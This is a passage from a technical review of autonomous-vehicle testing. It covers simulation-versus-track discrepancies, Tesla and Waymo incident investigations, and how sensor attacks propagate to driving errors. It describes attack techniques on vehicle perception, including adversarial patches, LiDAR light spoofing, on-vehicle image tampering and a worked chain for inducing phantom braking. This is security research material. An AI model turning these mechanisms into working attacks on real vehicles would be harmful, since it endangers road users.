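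In the missed failure, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. One of the two cases chosen as safest had a smaller simulated distance (5.45 m). The team had classed the missed failure as marginal because similar timings led to failures in simulation, and those failures were a better warning than its own safety margin. The simulator underestimated the danger in this case, but it was usually conservative, since the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated one in 17 of 23 runs.

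### Why the runs differed

Some of the variation came from the test equipment, such as the hand-triggered dummy and GPS errors in the car's starting position. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings achieved on the track. They compared paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two timed paths, with a metre and a second weighted equally. The distance was 5.1 to 10.9 between track and simulation, and 1.1 to 3.7 between repeated simulations. The average mismatch along the path was 0.9 to 1.4 between track and simulation, and 0.2 to 0.4 between repeated simulations.

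The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. Apollo would not start from the real car's exact starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car a little. LiDAR point density and computer timing may have differed too. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

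The team traced four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, because Apollo wavered between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision came from perception, when Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The study therefore provides more evidence about planning failures than perception failures. The diagnoses cover only the track runs, so a simulated failure that "held" on the track may have had a different cause in simulation.

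### Adding a real car, then real sensors

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) replaced the simulated parts in stages to find which part caused a mismatch between simulator and track. They used a Donkey Car, a small research vehicle, with a camera and a depth sensor that served as its LiDAR. Cameras around the room tracked the car's position 100 times a second.

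The baseline was a software-in-the-loop test. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car moved around the room, but its driving software received simulated images for each position. In the mixed-reality test, the software received the real sensor data with virtual objects added. In the fourth test, the car drove with no simulated input. Comparing the first two tests isolates the effect of a real car, and comparing the second and third isolates the effect of real sensors.

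The researchers tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network trained on about 180,000 camera images from the first room. The other was a modular system that grouped depth points into obstacles, planned a path and followed it. Each had to stay in its lane and avoid two obstacles. The obstacles stood on straights in the easy scenario, and on and just after a bend in the hard one. A third scenario used a different track in an unfamiliar room. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or lane departure.

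| Driving system and scenario | Fully physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
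| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

In total, the physical car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the fully simulated car in 5 of 29, but they failed in different scenarios. All five simulated failures were false alarms, from a scenario that the physical car always completed. The simulation also missed all seven physical failures, which came from scenarios in which the simulated car never failed. A study that compared only overall failure rates would have found a fairly good match.

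Using the real car with simulated images made little difference to these test outcomes, although it corrected the steering and speed. In simulation, the radius of left turns was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. This error disappeared with the physical car in the loop, because the same car was then making the turns. Yet the end-to-end system still left its lane in all five hard runs, because its input images were still simulated.

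Real sensor data had a much larger effect. The researchers measured how far the car's path strayed from the physical one using the Fréchet distance, the largest gap between two paths when both are followed without going back. For the end-to-end system in the hard scenario, the distance was 3.25 m in pure simulation, 3.55 m with the real car and 0.30 m in mixed reality. The first track was about 4 m across, so the first two paths barely resembled the physical one. For the modular system, the distances were 1.37, 1.49 and 0.84 m.

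A further test confirmed that perception caused the modular system's failures. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight hard runs, physically and in simulation. The difference between the physical and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m. The simulated depth data had been too clean to cause the late detections that led to the real crashes.

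The small number of trials limits some of these comparisons. The modular system's two failures in eight vehicle-in-the-loop trials do not differ significantly from either the four physical failures (*p* = 0.61) or zero failures (*p* = 0.47). The difference between five failures and none in the end-to-end system's hard scenario is much clearer (*p* = 0.008). The simulator was not photorealistic and the network had been trained on real images, so a better renderer or a different network could have produced fewer false alarms. The distance figures for straight-line driving also need correcting, because the simulated car cannot have travelled 30% farther than the real one at a 70% lower average speed in the same three-second trials.

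Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco recommend simulation for early, broad testing, vehicle-in-the-loop tests for refining control, and mixed reality for checking perception. Their results for this car support those recommendations, but also show how an intermediate test can mislead. An engineer who saw the end-to-end system fail in simulation and again with a real vehicle in the loop could easily have taken the second failure as confirmation of the first.

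### Attacks on two small research vehicles

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested attacks on two physical vehicles but had no matched simulation. The vehicles were a JetRacer, which steers like a car, and a Yahboom X3, whose wheels let it move in any direction. An onboard neural network used each camera image to predict a point to steer towards. There were ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

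For most of the attacks, the researchers assumed an attacker who had already broken into the vehicle's software and could alter images, delay them or change steering commands. Only the attack using the projected lane lines mentioned earlier entered through the camera lens. The table gives the results for the Yahboom. Steering deviation is the average difference between the steering command and its normal mean, and it was 0.018 without an attack.

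| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering command altered | 0.72 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Image altered in one calculation | 0.27 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Image altered in ten calculations | 0.42 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Image replaced by a synthetic one | 0.34 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Images delayed | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Images dropped | 0.08 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
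| False lane lines projected | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

The third row is the most useful hardware result. Researchers usually calculate an adversarial image on a separate computer, or pause the simulation while they do it. In this test, the vehicle's own processor did the calculation while driving, which took so much computing power that the control loop could not keep up. The researchers had estimated that processing an attacked image would take about 23 times as long as a normal one, but the measured increase corresponds to about 35 times. The attack also acted as a denial of service, which an offline test on stored images would not have revealed.

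Slower processing probably does not explain the steering error. Delaying the images cut the frame rate even more but changed the steering by only 0.07. However, the steering measure probably understates the harm from delays, because a command based on an old image can have a normal value and still arrive too late for the bend. The study did not measure the vehicle's distance from its intended path or report how often it left the lane.

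Some of the statistics are doubtful. The increase in processing time for delayed images has a standard deviation of 1,984 percentage points and a confidence interval that includes zero, but the paper marks it as highly significant. The paper also reports that the ten-step attack failed in 3.2% of trials, which is impossible with ten trials. The ten-step attack's large effect on processing time is clear despite these problems.

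### Scaling up from a small car

Results also differed between the two vehicles in that study. The Yahboom's stronger processor reduced the extra computing load from the ten-step attack by 27%, and the JetRacer was 18% more susceptible to altered steering commands. If results vary that much between two small machines running the same task, there is little reason to expect the same numbers from a two-tonne car with several kinds of sensor.

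Size also matters, because no single speed keeps both the perception task and the cornering forces the same for a model car and a full-size car. Suppose the full-size car is ten times as long and takes a bend ten times as wide. At ten times the speed, its camera records the same number of images per car length. But sideways acceleration is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius of the bend, so it is 10²/10 = 10 times as large. At √10 (about 3.2) times the speed, sideways acceleration is the same, but the camera records 3.2 times as many images per car length.

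At the Donkey Car's real speed of 0.61 m/s, on a curve with a radius of 1.14 m, its sideways acceleration is only 0.33 m/s². If the car, the curve and the speed were all scaled up tenfold, the acceleration would be 3.3 m/s², about as strong as the gentle braking in the stop-sign simulations. At that level, a passenger car leans on its suspension and its tyres start to affect its handling, but tests with the small car barely cover either effect.

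Small cars are still useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes a simulator makes. Tests on the Donkey Car showed that clean simulated depth data can hide late detections, and a full-size car's simulator could have the same fault. The tests don't establish how often that fault would change a verdict for a full-size car. In the mapping of 235 studies on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one that investigated whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

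### What 235 studies compared

The mapping also shows that researchers rarely carry a comparison through to the test verdict. In 48 of the 235 studies, the proposed testing method simulated the scene, the sensing and the control, while only three studies used real content for all three. The mapping classifies the reference used for comparison separately, so a study with a fully simulated method may still have compared it with reality. The reference had real content throughout in 55 studies and was fully simulated in only 14. Five of those 55 used recorded data without any physical experiment.

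Of the studies, 107 measured sensor or perception performance and 96 measured driving behaviour, but only 37 measured vehicle dynamics and 34 measured safety outcomes, such as collisions. Sixty-one studies combined at least two of these four kinds of metric, but only nine combined three or more, and three combined all four. Another 23 studies reported no metric. Fifteen studies proposed a way of reducing the gap but did not properly evaluate whether it worked.

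Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that realistic images do not prove that simulated and physical tests will give the same verdict. A difference in the images matters only if it changes how the car drives enough to turn a pass into a fail. The effect on driving and the effect on the verdict each need their own evidence, so reporting an image score and a collision rate in the same paper is not enough. The mapping did not establish how many studies had traced a difference from the images through the driving to the verdict.

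In the Lincoln tests, the digital twin contained textures made from tens of thousands of photographs, but Apollo found obstacles with LiDAR, so better photographs would probably not have changed whether it detected the pedestrian. A tiny difference in timing, however, can change the result of a test. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in a tenth of a second. If it brakes from that speed and stops 1 m short of a pedestrian in simulation, an extra delay of a tenth of a second on the real computer would cause a collision, even if every simulated image were perfect.

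An overall image score can also be high when an important part of the image is wrong. In the Donkey Car study, mixed-reality images with obstacles scored 0.93 for structural similarity to real ones, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. A high score was to be expected because most of each mixed-reality image was real. But a car steering between obstacles depends on their positions, and with two obstacles 1.6 m away, the virtual ones overlapped with the positions of the real ones by only 29%.

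The mapping therefore recommends benchmarks of paired runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, as in the table for the Lincoln. It also recommends separating routine scenarios from those near the limit between pass and fail. In the Lincoln tests, reducing the safety distance from 2.5 to 2.4 m would turn one of the five confirmed failures into a false alarm.

### Patterns fitted to one simulator

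Neither the Lincoln nor the Donkey Car was tested against attacks, and the mapping has no category for attacks among its research targets. Good agreement between simulation and physical vehicles in such tests may not extend to adversarial inputs, because an attacker chooses a pattern for its effect in a particular simulator.

Suppose that a pattern's effect in simulation, *S*, is the sum of its effect on a real camera and detector, *T*, and the simulator's error, *E*. Measure all three relative to their averages. For patterns picked at random, the errors cancel out, and the simulator looks accurate on average. An attacker, however, picks the pattern with the largest *S*. That pattern probably has a large real effect, but it probably also benefits from a large error in its favour. If *T* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with variances σ²ₜ and σ²ₑ, the expected real effect of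 a pattern with simulated effect *s* is:

*s* × σ²ₜ/(σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

If the two variances are equal, half of the simulated advantage disappears. A pattern that lowers detection by 40 percentage points more than average in simulation would lower it by only 20 points more in reality. Optimizing a pattern can make this loss worse than picking one from a random batch, because optimization searches for the pixel values to which the detector responds most, including fine details that a renderer preserves but a real lens or printer loses.

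The same reasoning applies whether the attacker fits the pattern to a renderer, a camera model or a copy of the detector. It applies to LiDAR too, where a simulation may allow false points that no real attacker could produce. Simulation can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If a researcher takes a pattern that works on real film and places it in a simulator that blurs the important details, the car passes a test that it would fail on the road.

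Moving a pattern from one renderer to another can weaken it. Many designers use a differentiable renderer, which lets them calculate how each change to a pattern affects the image and therefore the detector. Photorealistic simulators built on game engines such as Unreal do not allow this. *UNDREAM* (Phute, 2025) reports that a pattern optimized outside such a simulator often looks very different inside it and loses some of its effect. *ALLUDE* (2026) cites earlier work with the same finding and adds that many attack evaluations are tied to a specific renderer and an old detector.

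UNDREAM connects the two kinds of renderer, so a designer can optimize a pattern directly for the simulator that will test it. This removes one source of error from the simulated test and makes it a harder test of the driving software. It does not make the pattern more likely to work when printed, and it could fit the pattern even more closely to that one simulator.

Adversarial patches do not always lose much of their effectiveness when printed, particularly if designers prepare them for many different viewing conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that kept high success rates after printing, first when photographed and then in real scenes. But those rates were based on the detector's output, and in earlier tests a detector's errors on printed patterns did not predict whether a simulated car would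 stop.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested how attacks affect a robot's physical behaviour. A printed patch made a physical robot fail in every task tried, although the researchers had no access to the robot's model. Attacks were still less effective on physical robots than in simulation. Real scenes had more clutter, noise, motion blur and distortion, and the robot's motion smoothing partly compensated for bad decisions. A car's steering limits and tracker can have a similar effect, but they can also let errors build up, as with lane-centring.

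To measure how well an attack carries over between simulation and a physical vehicle, researchers would need matched clean and attacked runs in both. The clean runs matter because an attack's effect is hard to detect on a car that already fails half the time without it, as the modular Donkey Car did at the bend. At the Lincoln team's pace of 10 to 15 minutes a run, ten clean and ten attacked runs on a track would take three to five hours, after half a day of setup.

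## Road incidents and what they say about earlier tests

A test track allows perhaps twenty runs a day, while cars on public roads make thousands of trips. But nobody chooses the situations those cars meet, and after an incident investigators have to work out which part of the system failed. The published evidence suggests a possible mechanism by which driver-assisted Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and partly explains why driverless Waymo cars passed stopped school buses.

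### Flashing lights and object detectors

In 16 documented incidents, Teslas with Autopilot, a level 2 system, crashed into parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) accept driver distraction as a primary cause but also look for a technical one. The team, from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, tested whether flashing emergency lights disrupt object detection.

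The team filmed cars fitted with emergency lights, using the cameras of seven driver-assistance products. Two were level 2 systems, one of them in a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and five were level 1 devices. The team then ran four public detectors (YOLO, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet) on the video. This offline component-level test did not involve the products' own detectors, warnings or brakes.

In the Tesla recording, a Honda Civic had its emergency lights off for 15 seconds and on for 15. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in detecting the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it repeatedly dipped below 0.4 for YOLO v9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In a recording from another camera, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor in the laboratory measured the lamp flashing at the same rate. This match is good evidence that the flashes caused the dips.

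The size of the effect depended on the lamp and the ambient light. The team filmed 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue lamp and seven from a red and blue one. With the blue lamp, Faster R-CNN found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames. With the red and blue lamp, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. In films from a phone 5 m away, the lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have found the car in both conditions.

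Feldman and colleagues also added three trackers to Faster R-CNN and concluded that tracking does not make up for the lost detections. But they compared confidence scores, whereas a planner depends on whether the track survives. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If the detector missed the car for half of each cycle, it would miss about eight frames in a row at 20 frames a second. The trackers in the stop-sign simulations that delete a track after five or six misses would drop the car, but the one that waits 40 frames would keep it.

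The study therefore shows a possible mechanism but does not establish the cause of any crash. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to Tesla's detectors, footage from the crashed cars or the accident reports, and that they cannot explain why the cars' radar did not detect the parked vehicles. To establish a cause, investigators would need evidence from a crashed car's logs that the flashes made it stop detecting the emergency vehicle and that it would otherwise have braked. A comparison with unlit parked vehicles would also help. If driver-assisted cars hit those just as often, the lights would explain little.

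NHTSA told the team that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. This supports a link between the lights and the systems' failures but does not identify which component failed. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards reports of security flaws.

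### A defence tested on YouTube videos

The team first tried four existing methods for removing lens flare. With the best of them, Faster R-CNN's average confidence on videos of emergency vehicles was 0.59, compared with 0.63 without flare removal.

The team's own defence, Caracetamol, cleans each image with a neural network, then passes it to a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. It also runs the original detector on the original image and combines the two sets of detections. The table shows how retraining and cleaning affect detection in frames from YouTube videos.

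| Detector | Average confidence, original | Retrained | Retrained, cleaned images | Share above 0.5, before and after both | Share above 0.8, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 51%, 100% | 24%, 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 71%, 95% | 28%, 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 47%, 56% | 23%, 21% |

Retraining accounts for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain. For YOLO v3, cleaning the image and retraining the detector brought the confidence of every detection above 0.5 but left fewer above 0.8, so a car that acts only on very confident detections would have to rely on the original detector. Cleaning the image and running the retrained YOLO v3 took 26 milliseconds on one graphics card, or 38 images a second. Running the original detector afterwards on the same card would add about 21 milliseconds and cut the rate to 21 images a second.

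The scores also do not count false alarms. Ben-Gurion University's copy of the press article *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System* describes a trade-off in which a system that reacts to doubtful detections may brake hard for a cardboard box, while one that waits for high confidence may hit a vehicle.

Feldman and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot add adversarial perturbations to emergency lights. But they did not test an adaptive attack, and their results show that some lamps and flash patterns disrupt detectors more than others.

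### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo level 4 robotaxi came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. On 24 November, Topka (2025) of the regulator's defects office sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking about a software fix and a recall. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

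Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the company's explanation. Waymo's driving software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

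On this account, the car had recognized that it should stop for the bus, and the error arose in prediction and planning. A detector test on pictures of school buses would have missed the fault, as would a closed-loop test that ended when the car stopped. The test has to run until the bus retracts its stop arm, and testers would have to repeat it for each software release. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the fault first appeared in the August release, so those miles could not have revealed it.

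### Violations after the update

Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district as saying that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring it about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars may not have had it yet.

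Later incidents are stronger evidence. Blad (2026) reported in January, in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that Austin had documented 23 violations, some of them after the December recall, and that Atlanta had documented nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before 20 August, the recalled fault cannot explain those.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of a later incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a query to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere advise the car, about whether this was a school bus with active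 signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The remote worker's wrong answer contributed to the violation, but it may not be the only cause, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The car's query to the worker suggests that its perception software had low confidence about the bus or its signals, although the query could also have been a routine check. A test of this failure would have to include a remote worker, which the usual simulation and track tests do not.

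In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a remedy was adequate. The regulator said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

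Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the violations continued, but the fix may still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If there were two incidents a week before the fix and one a week afterwards, those nine weeks would produce 18 incidents and 20 later school weeks would produce 20, although the rate had halved. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that the total count is hidden, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change. Waymo's lack of citations since March is also hard to interpret, because schools close in summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

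### Which part failed

Waymo's filings on other incidents differ in how clearly they identify the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo says this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone, so planning, perception or both could have failed. Waymo finished updating the software in June, but California later barred its cars from freeways, and in November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes.

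In the flood recall, Waymo changed where its cars may drive before it had a final software fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote, the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flood risk was high. Waymo was still developing the final fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

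| Incidents | What the public record describes | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, recalled fault | Car yielded, then drove on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Prediction and planning, according to Waymo |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote worker gave a wrong answer | Remote assistance at least, with the probable cause undetermined |
| Other school-bus incidents after the fix | No published cause for the group | Not assigned |
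| Freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognize the zone, or both | Planning, perception or both, according to Waymo |
| Flooded road | Car detected water, slowed and continued | The response to a detected hazard, according to Waymo |

An operating limit reduces risk in a different way from a better detector or planner. Let *D*(*s*) be the share of driving that takes place in situation *s*, and *f*(*s*) the failure rate in that situation. The average failure rate is

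Σ *D*(*s*)*f*(*s*).

A software fix lowers *f*(*s*), while an operating limit lowers *D*(*s*). If a company keeps its cars off flood-prone roads during storms, the average improves even if the cars still handle floods badly. Operating limits work poorly against an attacker, who can choose a road and time when the cars are allowed to drive.

### What a fleet can measure

Driving on public roads reveals situations that testers did not anticipate. The flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, but the only incident in the filing's chronology dates from April 2026.

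Fleet data can also show how often something happens in ordinary traffic. In simulation and on a track, the failure rate depends on which scenarios the testers choose. After the single incident in Atlanta, NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

At that pace, the cars drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November. Twelve citations over that distance work out to one citation per 1.5 million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.9 million. The violation rate was probably higher, since some violations never lead to a citation.

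The violation rate is better measured per school bus encounter than per mile. Waymo's chief safety officer, whom Blad quotes, put these encounters at "thousands" a week. If that means 3,000, the 12 citations came from about 27,000 encounters, or one in 2,250. At that rate, 100 simulated encounters drawn at random from the same traffic would have a 96% chance of showing no violation. A tester who knew the circumstances that triggered the fault might have reproduced it in a few runs.

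These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but cars with the same software can fail together. In the freeway recall, Waymo lists five incidents in Phoenix on one day and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on another. Clusters like these make the calculated interval too narrow.

### Zero attacks in *n* trips

Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) quotes Waymo as providing over half a million trips a week, which is about 26 million a year. Suppose that a year passed with no successful attack on the cars' perception. Let *a* be the probability that a trip meets an attack, and *q* the probability that the attack then causes a violation. If trips are independent, the chance of no successful attack in *n* trips is

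(1 − *aq*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*naq*).

This drops below 5% when *naq* exceeds 3. With 26 million trips, we could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 8.7 million involved a successful attack. That would be useful for assessing the risk to passengers during that year.

A clean record would not show that the cars could resist an attack. If nobody attacked them, *a* would be zero, and the record would be clean even if every attack would have worked. If one trip in ten million were attacked, the year would include 2.6 attacked trips on average. Even if every attack worked (*q* = 1), the chance of a clean year would be e^(−2.6), or 7%, so a clean record could not rule out a car that fails every time it is attacked.

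To put a limit on *q*, a tester needs trips on which an attack takes place. If 29 independent attacked trips produce no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *q* is below 10% for that attack under those conditions. The controlled runs past altered signs therefore provide more evidence about those patterns than years of ordinary driving in the same production cars.

A year with no recorded attacks is also a poor guide to the next one. Attackers may try a method once someone has published it, which raises *a*, whereas floods do not become more common because cars handle them badly. A software update can also change *q*, and the 170 million driverless miles in Waymo's safety data by May 2026 come from many software versions. A count of zero may also miss attacks that no one recognized. If a car misses a sign because of a pattern that looks like graffiti, the company may record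 an ordinary perception error.

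## How a perception error becomes a driving error, or does not

After a road incident, outsiders can rarely tell which part of the car failed, but in an attack experiment, researchers know which error they introduced and can follow it through the software to see where it stops. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, traces errors theoretically, drawing each type of attack as a chain of errors from the sensor to the road, with a condition attached to each link.

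### What each link requires

The survey grades an error mainly by its precision (how closely the attacker controls it), its continuity (whether it persists from frame to frame), its intensity and its distance from the vehicle. The grades are coarse, but an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames cannot have high continuity. Attacks on the tracker need at least medium continuity, and attacks on trajectory prediction need high continuity. The error has to end up close to the car to make it brake or crash.

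The table gives some of the survey's chains. GNSS is satellite positioning, such as GPS.

| Attack | Error inside the system | Main conditions | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch hides an object from a camera | Missed object | High continuity, close object, no other sensor | Collision |
| Patch hides a traffic sign | Missed sign | High continuity, suitable scene, no map data | Rule violation |
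| Patch shifts an object's detected position | Track follows a false path | High precision, medium continuity, camera only | Braking or collision |
| Spoofed light adds an object to a LiDAR scan | False object | Medium continuity, close object, LiDAR dominates fusion | Braking |
| Spoofed light removes an object | Missed object | High continuity, close object, LiDAR dominates fusion | Collision |
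| False satellite signals | Wrong vehicle position | High continuity and intensity, GNSS dominates fusion | Leaving the road |
| Physical object fools camera and LiDAR | Missed object | High continuity, close object, both sensors fail | Collision |

Some of these errors affect driving directly. If the planner receives no information about a car ahead, it will not brake for that car. The effects of missed signs, delays and wrong predictions depend more on the scene. A car that misses a stop sign may still stop because its map contains the sign or because it is following a car that stops.

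One of the survey's rules is that a tracker can raise an error's continuity from medium to high, because it keeps an object in memory when detections flicker. This applies when an attacker wants a false object to persist. In a hiding attack, the same memory works against the attacker, as it did with the stop signs, and the survey says elsewhere that trackers tolerate occasional misses.

The chains also contain no probabilities. If five links each hold 90% of the time, given that the previous ones held, the whole chain succeeds in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts. An attack success rate measured on a detector covers only the start of the chain.

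Fifteen specialists reviewed the survey's graphs, each for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect of correctness, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. Their approval is good evidence that the graphs match the papers, but it can't show that a link holds on a real car if the paper only assumed it.

### A false car in the next lane

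The survey's worked example is a LiDAR attack that makes a car brake for a nonexistent car. In the short version of the chain of events, the false car appears directly in front, the detector reports it, the fusion stage accepts it and the planner brakes. According to the survey, this is hard to achieve within 5 m of newer sensors with robust detectors.

A longer chain avoids that difficulty by using the prediction module. Suppose the victim drives at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), and a false car appears 20 m ahead in the next lane, moving forward at 8 m/s and sideways at 1.2 m/s. In three seconds, it would move 3.6 m sideways, a full lane width, and the gap would shrink by 16.2 m. The predictor therefore forecasts a car cutting in 3.8 m ahead, and the planner may brake while the false car is still 20 m away.

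This forecast is sensitive to small position errors. If the predictor estimates sideways speed from two positions half a second apart, and each is wrong by 0.3 m in opposite directions, the estimate is off by 1.2 m/s. The false car then seems either to stay in its lane or to cut in twice as fast as intended. An earlier study led by the survey's first author found it much harder to keep a prediction wrong for six frames than for one.

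The next table compares this longer chain with the physical evidence, including the LiDAR trials described earlier.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Spoofed light produces false points | Measured on real sensors, and from a car at 60 km/h with an older sensor |
| The detector reports an object | Shown on a physical vehicle for a static false wall |
| The object survives fusion | Assumed, on condition that LiDAR outweighs the camera |
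| The tracker follows a moving false car | Inferred |
| The predictor forecasts a conflict | Shown physically with objects around a parked car, but not with spoofed light |
| The planner brakes | Shown for the static wall at up to 15 km/h, inferred for a moving false car |

The survey describes the longer chain as more feasible. However, the short chain is the one that has been completed on a physical vehicle, though only at low speed and with an older sensor. For the longer chain, the survey's claim that existing equipment can sustain a suitable moving object is still an inference.

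In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed objects around a parked car so that LiDAR errors made a predictor expect the car to move, which could make an approaching vehicle brake for it. According to the survey, Apollo would not make this mistake, because it may skip prediction for objects that are barely moving. Apollo also smooths an object's path before predicting it, and uses the vulnerable neural predictor only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

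The survey also includes three small experiments of its own on recorded drives from nuScenes. In one, changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker drop the car's track and start another. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the forecast for the real car disappeared. In another, an error of less than 1 m in the autonomous vehicle's own position produced a forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. These errors were inserted directly into the software and no planner was run, so the experiments are evidence for the links between perception and prediction but not for any effect on braking.

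### False boxes beside the road and on it

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked two detectors, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, which locate cars in three dimensions from a pair of camera images. They scored the detections in the usual way, then gave them to a planner and checked the planned path for collisions.

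The team used about 600 recorded scenes from KITTI for each setting. One neural network decided which detected objects were moving, and another chose speed limits by classifying the road as a street or a highway. The planner then looked for a path to a goal 15 m away, either in the same lane or in the lane to the left or right. If it found a path in *P* of *K* scenes and *C* of those paths led to a collision, the three safety measures were:

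success rate = *P*/*K*

collision rate = *C*/*P*

safe driving rate = (*P* − *C*)/*K*

The attacks were digital. A perturbation attack changed every pixel too slightly for people to notice, while a patch attack changed only a small disc. The team placed the patch either anywhere in the image or in the part that matched the car's intended direction. The table gives percentages before and after some of these attacks for a car staying in its lane. Average precision combines missed objects and false detections into one score, here for the objects easiest to detect.

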